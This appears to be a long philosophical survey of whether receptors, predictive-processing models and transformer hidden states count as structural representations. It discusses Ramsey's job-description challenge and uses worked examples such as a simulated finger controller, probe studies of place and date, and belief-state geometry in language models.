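The cricket's cell helps it escape bats, which emit ultrasound. Suppose the cell fires 50 times as fast when ultrasound is present as when it is absent. If we changed this ratio to 100 but kept each state tied to the right condition, the cricket would escape just as often. So the cricket uses the two states but not the relation between them. Artiga thinks that critics such as Morgan are right that receptors are structural representations on the first reading, but that defenders probably have a stricter reading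 in mind.

The bee does use a relation. Artiga imagines a child painting all the flowers in a garden pink, so that the local bees learn to link pink with nectar. When the paint comes off, the link is useless. Bees that live near sunflowers and link yellow with nectar do better because their link corresponds to a lasting connection in the world. But Artiga points out that such a link may consist of just two connected detectors, so the second reading is still too weak to distinguish maps from receptors.

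The stricter readings exclude simple detectors, but Artiga suspects that only the added features then make a mechanism seem like a representation. The ability to deal with absent things, for example, may be enough on its own, whatever the mechanism's structure. Artiga also doubts that the added features form a natural group. Biological clocks, for instance, can keep time for days without direct input from their surroundings, yet they may be no more than detectors of the time of day.

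The evolved robot suggests an answer to the first worry. Its receptor guided a search for an absent target without resembling the target, while a key resembles its lock but is useless away from it. Neither the receptor nor the key seems to represent anything, so representation may require both resemblance and detachment. The second worry is serious for anyone who thinks "structural representation" names a scientific kind. It matters less for Ramsey, who requires only a recognisable role and doesn't expect representations to share an essence.

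### Accepting some receptors, or giving up the answer

Another response is to accept that some receptors represent. Morgan allows that structural representations may be genuine but denies that they are distinctively mental, because plants have them too. On this view, inner maps seem special only because people confuse them with the mental models used in memory and imagination, which need a richer theory.

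Gładziejewski's co-author Miłkowski also favours a broader view. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, a commentary on a book by Gładziejewski, he argues against the claim that only structural representations are genuine, and says that relying on Ramsey's classification has led Gładziejewski astray. He adds that one of Gładziejewski's conditions is too strong and excludes biologically plausible cases.

The danger is that thermostats and guns will count as representing too. Facchin discusses Robert Rupert's proposal to avoid this by counting receptors as representations only if they contribute to intelligent behaviour through distinctively cognitive processing. Facchin replies that Rupert doesn't explain what makes processing distinctively cognitive. The answer can't be that it occurs only in minds, since predictive coding began as a method of compressing data.

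A smaller concession would be to count receptors as representations only if they meet all four conditions for a single target. That would include the capacitor and perhaps some biological clocks, but not thermostat strips or firing pins. Representation would no longer be distinctively psychological, as Morgan already accepts, but most mechanisms would still not represent anything.

In 2021, Facchin preferred to give up structural representation as an answer to Ramsey, and denied that this discredits Ramsey's test. We might suspect the test if every kind of representation failed it, but Facchin's argument does not rule out input-output representations, such as the signals that stand for numbers inside an adding machine.

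He has since withdrawn part of the argument. Facchin, in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, distinguishes four things that philosophers have called structural representations:

- A *structural map* is a single vehicle whose parts match the parts of its target.
- A *structural simulation* is a computation whose steps match changes in its target. For example, a shop's computer might take a stock of 20 items and sales of 3 and compute a new stock of 17.
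- A *structural space* is the range of states an indicator can be in, such as all the possible heights of the mercury in a thermometer.
- *Structural dynamics* are the order and timing of the states an indicator actually goes through.

The lengths of a thermostat's strip form a structural space, and the strip's changes over a day have structural dynamics. But the strip isn't a structural map, because no single length resembles a temperature. Gładziejewski's conditions are about structural maps, so Facchin now says he was wrong to claim that indicators meet them. The capacitor seems to fail for the same reason, since its charge at any moment has no parts that match parts of the fumes.

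This strict reading stops the thermostat from meeting Gładziejewski's conditions, but it also requires a single vehicle in the brain whose parts match parts of the world, and Facchin argues that nobody has found one. If we allow sequences of states instead, as the rat's route planning suggests we should, we can't exclude the capacitor just because its resemblance to the fumes is spread over time. We would have to identify something the rat does with its sequences that the alarm doesn't do with its charge, such as comparing two routes before taking either.

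## Which verdict to give on generative models

Philosophers can agree about how every part of a predictive system works and still disagree about whether it represents anything. The reason is easier to see in a system with a single variable. In *Neural representation in active inference*, Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues (2023) simulate a "finger" whose controller has a sensor for the finger's angle, an estimate of that angle, and a built-in expectation that the finger is horizontal.

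If the finger is fixed at vertical (90°), the sensor pulls the estimate towards that angle while the expectation pulls it towards horizontal (0°). The simulation gives the two equal weight, so the estimate settles at 45°. If the finger can move, the controller also reduces the error by moving the finger towards the estimate. The estimate then falls further and the finger follows, until both reach 0° after about 100 steps.

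### Taking the model literally

Gładziejewski and Daniel Williams hold that generative models literally represent. Williams defends this view against Anderson and Chemero, who point out that "prediction" has two senses. A falling barometer predicts rain merely by being correlated with it, while a forecaster predicts rain from a model of the atmosphere. Anderson and Chemero think the evidence for predictive processing shows only that brains predict the way barometers do. Williams replies that this doesn't explain how brains anticipate their input so well, or what they gain by it. On his account, brains anticipate input well because their models match its causes, and they use these models to keep the body in conditions it can survive.

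This reply is weak for the finger. Suppose the finger moves at a speed proportional to the gap between its angle, a, and the estimate. If the estimate settles quickly, it is always a/2, so the gap is a − a/2 = a/2. We could therefore remove the estimate, connect the sensor directly to the motor, and get the same movement. A spring in thick oil would do much the same. But such a shortcut would be much harder to find for an animal that has to anticipate how a tiger, a fence and its own movements will together change what it sees. Williams's argument is strongest for the kind of model that animal would need.

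The main difficulty for realism is that it needs a physical structure in the brain that resembles the world, which Facchin argues nobody has found. Some of the theory's developers also make the resemblance sound less certain than Williams does. Pezzulo and colleagues, who include Karl Friston, write that the hidden states in an organism's model need not correspond to the hidden states of the world, or even resemble them. A model might sort something that varies continuously into a few categories. Their claim is compatible with a partial match, since a map can also divide continuous heights into coloured bands, but it means a realist has to show that a particular model resembles its target.

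Williams accepts that these models are partial, since an animal's brain models only the patterns that matter to its survival and treats the rest as noise. Critics who see the brain as a controller of action take this as a reason to drop representation, but Williams answers that a selective model is still a model. Andy Clark's position is harder to classify. In *Predicting Peace*, he asks what remains of the idea of inner states with familiar contents, and says the answer is "not clear-cut". He also thinks that brains combine rich models with quick responses that don't need a model.

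The finding that would count most against realism is that animals do just as well when something distorts the structure of their supposed models.

### Treating the model as a useful fiction

Adrian Downey thinks scientists may need to describe predictive brains in representational terms, but that these descriptions aren't literally true. Downey first argues that the theory's basic posits don't represent anything. Prediction and error signals pass only between neighbouring levels, so we can describe them as causes and effects. A prior just makes some outcomes more likely than others, as the pump in a garden fountain keeps most of the water in the lower bowl.

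Downey compares any representational talk that scientists can't do without to make-believe. A child pretends that the bubbles from a bubble machine are spaceships, and that a ship escapes if it floats over the garden fence. The ships aren't real, but the child can use the game to keep an accurate count of the bubbles that cross the fence. In the same way, neuroscientists can use talk of predictions and hypotheses to keep track of real causal processes in the brain.

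This works well for the finger. "The controller thinks the finger is at 45°" conveniently gives the value of one variable, and we lose nothing by stating that value directly. But scientists also talk of accurate and inaccurate models to explain why an animal succeeds in one environment and fails in another. The match between the animal's inner structure and its surroundings would have to constrain that story, as the bubbles constrain the child's. If the match really explains the success, Downey has to say what more a real representation would need.

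Another possible reply to Downey, who treats the posits one at a time, is that a representation can have parts that don't represent. Dolega makes this point in *Moderate Predictive Processing* with the rat's place cells. Each cell may be only a detector, but together the cells can still work as a map.

Downey builds on Nico Orlandi's arguments, but Orlandi does not go as far. Orlandi thinks the outcome of perception, the winning hypothesis, does represent, because an animal can use it in planning when whatever caused it is absent. Downey rejects this partly by assuming that organisms are in direct contact with their surroundings, which few realists about representation would grant.

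### Moving the dispute to content

Dolega observes that Orlandi and Gładziejewski both apply Ramsey's test but reach opposite conclusions about the early stages of vision. Orlandi regards these stages as mere detectors. But in predictive processing, every level works the same way, by correcting its own estimates. If this counts as representing at the top of the hierarchy, it is hard to see why it wouldn't at the bottom.

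The same fact is a problem for realists, since a level in the middle of the hierarchy predicts only the activity of the level below. It is therefore unclear whether the middle level stands for a tiger or for the state of that lower level. Dolega concludes that both camps can accept that these structures work as models and should argue about what the models are about.

Dolega adds that some useful models may not correspond to anything definite. Tastiness, for example, depends on the animal as well as the food. And if two things always occur together, a system might wrongly infer a common cause and go on predicting well until one occurs without the other. The imaginary cause is less of a problem than it looks, since a map can show an island that doesn't exist, but it makes it harder to infer a model's content from its success.

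Critics who think that receptors can also meet Gładziejewski's conditions would reject Dolega's starting point, because they would deny that meeting those conditions shows a representational job. Radical enactivists such as Hutto and Myin deny that resemblance can yield content at all, which is a separate challenge concerning Ramsey's other demand.

### A robot cricket

Facchin (2021), in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, makes an argument about content that doesn't rely on Ramsey's test. He grants realists their own theory of content and checks whether anything in a simple working predictor has content by that theory. His example is the type of network Bovet designed, which also controlled the robot in the T-shaped maze.

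In this experiment, Bovet's robot imitated a female cricket approaching a singing male. When a cricket turns left, its view sweeps to the right, and a reflex that steadies the view would turn it back. Real crickets seem to suppress the reflex by predicting the sweep. The robot had linked networks for "hearing" (which used light), vision, movement and battery level. It learned by strengthening connections between units active at the same time. During training, its battery level rose whenever it reached the source of the "sound".

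Bovet then raised the battery level that the network expected. The mismatch spread through the network as prediction error, and the robot reduced it by heading for the source. To test the role of prediction, Bovet added noise that made the robot swerve, and compared its behaviour with and without the connections between movement and vision. Without them, the robot couldn't predict how each swerve would change its view. The steadying reflex kept interfering, so the robot zigzagged and often failed to arrive. With the connections, it reached the source quickly.

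The network therefore contains a small generative model, and the robot's success depends on it. Facchin argues that its patterns of activity still don't represent:

1. A representation has definite content about something in the world beyond the system's sensors.
2. According to realists, this content comes from a resemblance that the system exploits.
3. A system can exploit a resemblance only to things that matter to its function.
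4. Bovet specified the functions of the network's parts only in terms of the states of sensors and motors. For example, each unit for current vision has to match the brightness of one pixel.
5. So the patterns have no content of the required kind.

Facchin thinks the connections don't represent anything either. They learn only how sensor and motor states are related, and his objection that weights can't match the world one-to-one applies here too. He concludes that the network has a practical mastery of how its movements change its input, without representing anything.

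The first premise is less secure than it looks. Facchin supports it partly by arguing that a state about the sensors could never be wrong. This is plausible for a state that represents whatever triggers it, but a prediction about the sensors can be wrong. If the network predicts that the camera image will sweep to the right and it sweeps to the left, the prediction is false. Facchin also argues that neuroscientists assign contents such as faces, not patterns on the retina. That is a good reason to think that the robot lacks the contents neuroscientists usually look for, but not that it has no contents at all.

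### How far the argument generalises

Facchin admits that he can't prove his conclusion for every predictive system. He argues that adding more levels wouldn't produce representations, since each would predict only the level below. Adding estimates of precision wouldn't either, since they only adjust signals that don't represent. He allows that someone might build a network whose connections do match the world one-to-one, or show that patterns in higher levels exploit a resemblance to distant things. Extending his conclusion from perception and action to the whole mind depends on predictive processing explaining all of cognition, which he assumes for the sake of argument and calls highly speculative.

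The biggest obstacle is the fourth premise. Bovet said that the robots had no purpose. Suppose a company copied the circuit exactly and sold it as a machine for finding lamps. Its function would then be to find lamps, and the premise would be false, even though the circuit was the same. Animals are more like the lamp-finder, because evolution favours brains that help them find food and mates.

Facchin replies that predictive processing itself describes the brain's task as reducing error in its sensory input. Its defenders say that some perceptual illusions are the best percepts available, so a brain that produces one isn't malfunctioning. It would be malfunctioning if its function were to perceive the world accurately. When critics ask why a brain that minimises error doesn't seek out a dark, predictable room, defenders answer that an animal's model doesn't predict darkness, so a dark room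 would produce errors. They don't appeal to another function of the brain, such as finding mates.

Neither point is decisive. A doctor who makes the best possible diagnosis from misleading symptoms has done the job well, but the job was still to identify the illness. As for the dark room, animals plausibly have models that predict food and light because ancestors with such models survived, so the models' function still involves the outside world.

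Suppose the finger's sensor always reads 10° too low. The finger comes to rest when the reading is 0°, so its real angle is 10°. The estimate matches both the reading and the expectation, so there is no prediction error. The controller has succeeded if its function is to bring the *reading* to zero, but it has failed if its function is to make the *finger* horizontal. We can't find out which by examining the circuit, because the answer depends on why someone built it.

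Perhaps the estimate has both contents, one for explaining the circuit and the other for explaining what the finger does. Facchin considers a similar suggestion from a reviewer and asks when such a state would be wrong. If it is wrong when either condition fails, its content seems to be "the reading is 0° *and* the finger is horizontal". If it is wrong only when both fail, its content is "the reading is 0° *or* the finger is horizontal". If only one condition matters, its content is that condition alone. In each case the state has a single content, though Facchin calls the argument too quick to be conclusive.

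### What the signals are for

Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, also use two theories of content, but apply one to models and the other to the signals that pass between models. They accept that models represent by resemblance. For the signals, they use Ruth Millikan's *teleosemantics*, on which a signal's content depends on what its sender and receiver were selected to achieve together.

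Their example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. A higher level of its brain sends lower levels a prediction of the sensations of pressing the lever, and they adjust to it. The prediction is false at first, but it also has a directive role because it helps bring about the movement that makes it true. An error signal represents the difference between what the system predicted and what happened. In the finger example, the expectation "horizontal" would likewise be both a false description and an instruction.

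Pain and Mann set aside whether predictive systems represent at all, and write for readers who already think they do. But their view bears on Facchin's fourth premise, because they argue that the function of reducing prediction error amounts to the function of representing the world accurately. They link the two through *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Following Jakob Hohwy, they hold that a model which reduces prediction error over the long term increases its mutual information with the world.

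The faulty sensor is a counterexample to the last step. If we remove the built-in expectation and set the finger at different angles, every estimate is wrong by exactly 10°, always too low. Yet the mutual information is as high as with a perfect sensor, because anyone who knew about the fault could recover the true angle. The appeal to selection is more convincing, since the rat presses the lever as a result of having received food. Facchin denies that Bovet's robot acquired functions in this way, because its learning just links units that are active together. The two systems learned differently, so both sides could be right about their own example.

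### Degrees instead of a verdict

Rutar, Wiese and Kwisthout (2022), in *From representations in predictive processing to degrees of representational features*, assume that representations exist and ask how strongly a system has the features that make representations useful. They measure structural similarity by how many relations a model preserves and how finely it divides the possible states. A weather model that distinguishes only "wet" from "dry" is coarser than one that distinguishes drizzle from a storm.

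Decoupling also comes in degrees. Some brain areas depend more than others on external input, and the brain can regulate this dependence by giving prediction errors more or less weight. For a finger that can't move from the vertical,

estimate = w × 90° + (1 − w) × 0°,

where w is the sensor's share of the weight. The estimate is 45° when w is 0.5, 9° when w is 0.1, and 0° when the controller ignores the sensor. Rutar and colleagues argue that behaviour suffers when a system regulates such features badly, and they connect this with hallucinations under psychedelics and with children who apply a category too widely.

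This proposal makes part of a philosophical dispute measurable. But more decoupling doesn't always mean better representation. At w = 0 the estimate is completely independent of the finger and useless as a guide to it. The estimate could still be useful if the controller could work out the finger's position from the movements it had ordered.

Others have made similar proposals. Pezzulo and colleagues describe a gradual transition from models that control ongoing action to models that support planning and imagination. Pohl (2026) separates several questions about a neural response: whether it is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, unaffected by other features, and used further on in the brain. These measures clarify what a neuroscientist has found, but the firing pin of a gun would score well on most of them. We can use a scale to show that a rat's map has more of some property than a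 firing pin, but we still need an argument that this property is the one that matters for representation.

### Which disagreements are about facts

None of these philosophers, apart from Pezzulo and colleagues, discusses the finger, but their views imply roughly the following about its estimate.

| View | What it implies about the estimate | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Gładziejewski and Williams | A marginal case, with almost no structure to match | Distorting a richer model does no harm |
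| Downey | "It thinks the finger is at 45°" is useful shorthand | Success that only a real match with the world can explain |
| Facchin | At most it matches the sensor, so it doesn't represent the finger | A predictor that exploits a resemblance to something beyond its sensors |
| Dolega | It works as a model, but of the finger or of the reading? | A difference in function between high and low levels |
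| Rutar and colleagues | Little structure, and adjustable decoupling | Changes in degree that don't affect behaviour |
| Pain and Mann | The signal behind it describes the finger and directs its movement | Signals whose success we can explain without the outside world |

They could all agree about what the finger does, including that a spring could replace its controller. Whether to call the estimate a very simple representation is then a question about how to use the word "representation", and the answer wouldn't change any prediction about the finger.

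Much of the disagreement about brains is about facts. Experiments could show whether an animal's behaviour depends on relations inside a model or on a shortcut like the spring, and whether the model still matches its target when the input stops. Whether a state is about the world or only about the senses depends partly on the system's history and partly on a theory of how history gives things functions.

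Realism is the best verdict on a model that passes such tests, because the model's match with the world would explain the animal's success even when the target is absent. The rat's place cells have come closest to passing so far. Nobody has yet run the tests on the much larger models that predictive processing posits.

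## Which parts of a transformer could resemble something, and what has been measured

Anyone with a copy of a transformer's weights can run it on a text and record every number it computes. Nobody has to guess what the physical parts are, a difficulty Gładziejewski faced with brains. But a transformer has several kinds of parts, and some would make better maps than others.

The weights are one candidate, but Facchin's objection to finding a map in a network's connections applies to them too. They also stay the same from one text to the next, so they can't represent anything a particular text introduces.

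A single hidden state changes with the text. Researchers often look for a *direction* in activation space, which is a fixed list of multipliers, one for each number in a hidden state. With the hidden state (2, −1, 3) and the direction (10, 5, 8), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results (the *dot product*) gives 20 − 5 + 24 = 39. If this sum always equalled the latitude of the place just named, the direction would work like the scale on a thermometer. Hidden states for different places would differ along this direction as the places differ in latitude, but no single hidden state would have parts that matched several places. In Facchin's terms, the hidden states would form a structural space and not a structural map.

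The most map-like candidate is the set of hidden states that a layer holds for all the positions in a text.

### Hidden states that exist together

Facchin argued that the distances in an activation space aren't physically there, because a network is in only one of its possible states at a time. This is true of a network with a single pattern of activity. But a transformer that processes a text about a station, a church and a school has a hidden state for each of these words at the same layer. During text generation, the software normally keeps lists of numbers derived from the earlier hidden states in memory, so the differences among these lists are differences among physical states of the computer.

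Attention can make these differences matter. At each position, the model multiplies the hidden state by learned weights to produce a *query* and a *key*, two lists of n numbers each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, set out the standard equation. The share of attention that goes from the current position to position s is

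aₛ = exp(q · kₛ / √n) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √n)

where q is the current position's query, kₛ is the key at position s, and the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones.

Suppose the query is (2, 0) and two earlier keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we leave out the √n and all other positions, the dot products are 2 and 0, and the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. If we turn all three lists through a right angle, they become (0, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the shares stay the same. If we instead turn only the first key, the shares become equal. So attention depends on the positions of the lists relative to one another, much as a walker's route depends on the layout of a map and not on which way up they hold it.

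This shows that relations among hidden states could do what relations on a map do, but not that any particular relation does. Attention compares queries with keys, and the learned weights that produce them from hidden states may stretch some differences between those states and remove others. Two hidden states that look close in a researcher's plot may therefore be far apart in the model's comparison.

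### Nominal and structured representations

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, also treats attention as the feature that makes relations between vectors usable, and argues that a transformer contains several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Some representations are *nominal*, meaning that relations among the vehicles mirror nothing. Mallory gives some ways of dividing text into tokens as an example. If a vocabulary lists "cat" as number 2,368 and "dog" as number 5,679 (invented figures), each number stands for a word, but the gap between the numbers doesn't reflect any relation between cats and dogs.

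In an *analogue* system, relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things represented. Mallory calls such a system *structural* only if some operation uses those relations, which is close to requiring that the system exploit a resemblance. A recurrent network, an older kind of language model, compresses the text so far into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. It could have an analogue format, but by Mallory's definition it would lack structural representations.

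Mallory used to require a one-to-one match between vehicles and things, but now accepts, following Corey Maley, that several vehicles may stand for the same thing. The looser requirement is necessary for transformers, because a word that occurs ten times in a text has ten hidden states at every layer.

### Words on a grid

In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt alone can rearrange a model's hidden states. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the text without any change in the weights. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a word directly above, below, left or right, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words visited.

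For each word, they averaged the hidden states at layer 26 of 32 from its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens. They then used principal component analysis to plot these averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With enough text, neighbours on the grid became neighbours in the plot, and the whole plot looked like a somewhat uneven grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were still close together at layer 6, presumably because both are fruit. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

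A plot can mislead, so they also measured the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over neighbouring words i and j.

Suppose four words form a ring, and their hidden states lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If the words are in ring order around the square, E is 4. If two neighboring words swap places, two of the four distances become diagonals, and E rises to 6. In Llama, E fell as the text grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure correctly before it can make valid predictions.

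They also tried words that already have an order, arranging the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order and giving the model pairs of neighbours from it. The ordinary weekly cycle still dominated the plot, but the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth directions of greatest variation. The same hidden states can therefore contain one arrangement from training and another from the prompt.

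The grid experiment comes closer to finding a map than most work on transformers, because all 16 words are in the same text and their hidden states exist together. But each point in the plot is an average of one word's hidden states, and the network contains only the separate states, not their average.

### Copying as a source of the grid

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) plotted the individual hidden states and found that those for "math" scattered into groups according to the preceding word. When "plane" came before "math", for example, the hidden state lay between the average for "plane" and the average for "math".

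Arditi's explanation is that some attention heads (units that carry out attention within a layer) copy information from the previous position. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so the average for each word includes a little of all its neighbours. To show that this is enough to produce a grid, Arditi generated 16 random lists of 4,096 numbers, one for each word. A plot of these lists had no visible structure, but adding to each list the average of its neighbours' lists produced a clear grid.

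A ring of ten words gives a simple example. Each word's list starts with length 1 and at right angles to all the others, so the squared distance between any two words is 2. Adding the average of its two neighbours' lists to each word's list reduces the squared distance between neighbours to 1. The squared distance rises to 2.5 between words two steps apart and to 3 between all other pairs. The distances now reflect the ring, though each step used only a word and its immediate neighbours.

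Arditi accepts that real attention heads do more than add one list to another, and that the toy model doesn't explain why the grid appears only after a lot of text even though the copying starts immediately.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, think copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring made of the same 16 words. When the text contained equal amounts of each, they recovered both shapes from the averaged hidden states, in sets of directions at right angles to each other. They argue that a model which only copied neighbours would produce a single blend. This isn't obvious, because principal component analysis can sometimes separate two patterns that have been added together. It is also awkward for their view that the ring's energy rose from 0.785 with a short text to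 0.828 with a long one, since lower values mean a better match in their version of the energy.

A resemblance produced by copying would still be real, just as a map drawn by a simple machine can be as good as any other. But copying can make hidden states resemble a grid even if the model makes no further use of it.

### Colours

Most research on resemblance in language models concerns patterns learned in training rather than patterns set up by a prompt. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared hidden states for 18 colour words with CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which distance approximates how different two colours look. The hidden states came from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, transformers trained only on text.

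One of their two methods compares similarities. If turquoise looks more like green than like red, the hidden state for "turquoise" should be closer to the one for "green" than to the one for "red". The other method fits a linear map, which predicts each colour's coordinates by combining the numbers in its hidden state in fixed proportions. With so few colour words and so many numbers in each hidden state, such a map could fit almost anything, so they also tested how well it could predict random targets, as a control. Williams describes the correspondence they found as modest but statistically significant.

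### Places and dates

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on two families of language models, Llama-2 and Pythia. They gave a model the name of a place, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The probe predicted latitude and longitude, each as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. For people's names, artwork titles and news headlines, probes predicted a date in the same way.

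They tested each probe on names that it had not met in training and measured its success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. These are their results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B, at a layer 60% of the way through:

| What the probe predicted | Names in the dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 |
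| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Years in which historical figures died | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Probes that could combine the numbers in non-linear ways did hardly any better. On the world dataset, R² rose from 0.911 to 0.926.

However, a probe can supply geographic information that the model lacks. Suppose the hidden states contain nothing about a place's location except its country. During training, the probe could learn the average latitude and longitude of each country and put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well on a world map even though the hidden states contained no information about where the countries are.

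Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out a place's country. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. This suggests that the hidden states contain more than country membership. Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak evidence, because the model might instead group places by regions that cross borders.

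They also ran each name through the model separately, so the hidden states for "Paris" and "Cairo" never existed together in the experiment. They assembled the map in their plots afterwards from thousands of runs, which means they measured a structural space rather than a structural map. If a text mentioned both cities, both hidden states would be in the network at once and attention could compare them, but a probe on single names doesn't test that.

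### A belief about a hidden source

Researchers chose places and colours because people already have maps of them. Other research uses a mathematical account of what a predictor must track to work out in advance what shape the hidden states should form.

Suppose a machine prints 1s and 0s and is always in one of two modes. In mode A it prints "1" with probability 0.8, and in mode B with probability 0.3. After each digit it stays in the same mode with probability 0.9. Mathematicians call this a *hidden Markov model*, because an observer sees the digits but never the mode. (The modes are usually called hidden states too, but here that term is reserved for the transformer.)

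An observer who starts with even odds and sees a "1" can update in three steps:

1. The probability that the machine was in mode A when it printed the digit is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73.
2. The machine may then have switched, so the probability that it is in mode A now is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.
3. The probability that the next digit is another "1" is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

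The pair of probabilities after the second step, 0.68 for mode A and 0.32 for mode B, is called the *belief state*. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that anything holds a belief.

Good prediction requires more than the latest digit. The probability of another "1" is 0.69 after the digits 1, 1, but only 0.55 after 0, 1. The belief state contains all the information in the earlier digits that helps predict later ones, so an observer who has it can discard the digits.

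In this example, though, the belief state and the next-digit prediction carry the same information. If b is the probability of mode A, the probability of a "1" is 0.3 + 0.5b, so each can be worked out from the other. A probe that found b in a transformer might just have found the next-digit probability, which the network has to compute anyway.

Different belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit. This happens in a process called Random–Random–XOR, which prints two random digits, then a "1" if they differ or a "0" if they are the same, and starts again. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun. Whether the first digit is "0" or "1", the second is equally likely to be either. But if the second is "1", the third will be "1" if the first was "0", and "0" if the first was "1". The observer therefore has to keep the two belief states distinct after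 the first digit in order to predict the third.

### Reading beliefs off a small transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of such processes. The residual stream is the sequence of hidden states at one position from layer to layer. Their first process, Mess3, has three modes and three tokens. A belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one mode. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal.

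They worked out the correct belief state b for each input sequence and recorded the transformer's final hidden state a, which had 64 numbers. They then used linear regression to find the weights W and constants c that best satisfied

b ≈ Wa + c.

When they plotted Wa + c for all the sequences, the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states so that each hidden state was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle. This shows that regression would not produce the fractal from just any set of hidden states.

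In Mess3, as in the two-mode machine, belief states and next-token predictions determine each other. Random–Random–XOR was the better test because different belief states can give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the belief states they had read off the transformer. These matched the distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. So the transformer had distinguished between histories even when the difference did not affect its next prediction.

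This second pattern appeared only when the hidden states from all layers were joined into one long list. So the vehicle, if there is one, is the whole stack of hidden states at a position.

A transformer didn't have to work this way, because it can use attention to look back at an earlier digit when it needs it. An observer who has thrown the digits away can't. Shai and colleagues say that the argument from good prediction to belief states is less straightforward for transformers than for recurrent networks. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves Random–Random–XOR perfectly, although linear regression can't find the belief states in it. We therefore know from experiments, not from the mathematics, that trained transformers do contain belief states in this form. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer reaches them by anything like the three steps above.

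Piotrowski and colleagues studied those steps in a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Exact updating goes through the tokens in order, but attention processes all earlier positions at once. They found that attention adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with smaller corrections for older tokens. Applied to the two-mode machine, the same shortcut would start at 0.5, add 0.227 for the latest "1", and multiply the correction by 0.8 for each step further back. After three 1s in a row, it would give an impossible probability of 1.05 that the machine was in mode A when it printed the last 1. The exact probability is 0.90. In the transformer, too, the hidden states just after attention formed a fractal of the wrong shape, and a further step, which transforms each position separately, corrected the shape.

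In this small network, the shares of attention depended almost entirely on how far back a token was and hardly at all on which token it was. Attention built a belief state here without responding to relations among the contents of hidden states, although it is capable of doing so.

### Belief states in large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from small networks to six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters, with stretches such as "F Q V F Q", generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models themselves, so those are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

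Each sequence had its own linear probe for belief states, fitted to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the language model. Probes for shuffled or random belief states failed almost completely.

They then asked how well a probe could predict the belief state from the correct next-letter probabilities alone. For two of their four families of processes, predictions from the language models' hidden states were better than predictions from those probabilities. For a third the result varied, and for Mess3 the comparison is impossible.

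Another control gave the models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, then tested how well a probe could predict the belief states that the full process would assign to the same letters. For three of the four families, R² was still surprisingly high. Much of a high R² may therefore come from traces of the last few letters, which any language model's hidden states are likely to contain. R² was usually higher for the real sequences, though, and the size of the difference roughly followed what the theory predicted for each process.

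### What a successful probe leaves open

These controls make it unlikely that the probes found patterns in noise, but they don't show that the rest of the model uses what the probes found. Millière and Buckner call decoding alone "merely correlational", and Gurnee and Tegmark give the same warning about their own probes.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 7) and the next layer uses only the first number. A probe can read the 7 perfectly, but changing it to 9 would make no difference to the output. Someone could also train a probe to read the temperature off the length of a thermostat's strip, with an R² close to 1, even though the strip doesn't represent the temperature. In Dretske's terms, a probe shows that a hidden state indicates something, and Ramsey's challenge is to explain what more makes it a representation. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change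 the hidden state and see what happens to the output, as Balcells and colleagues and several others have done.

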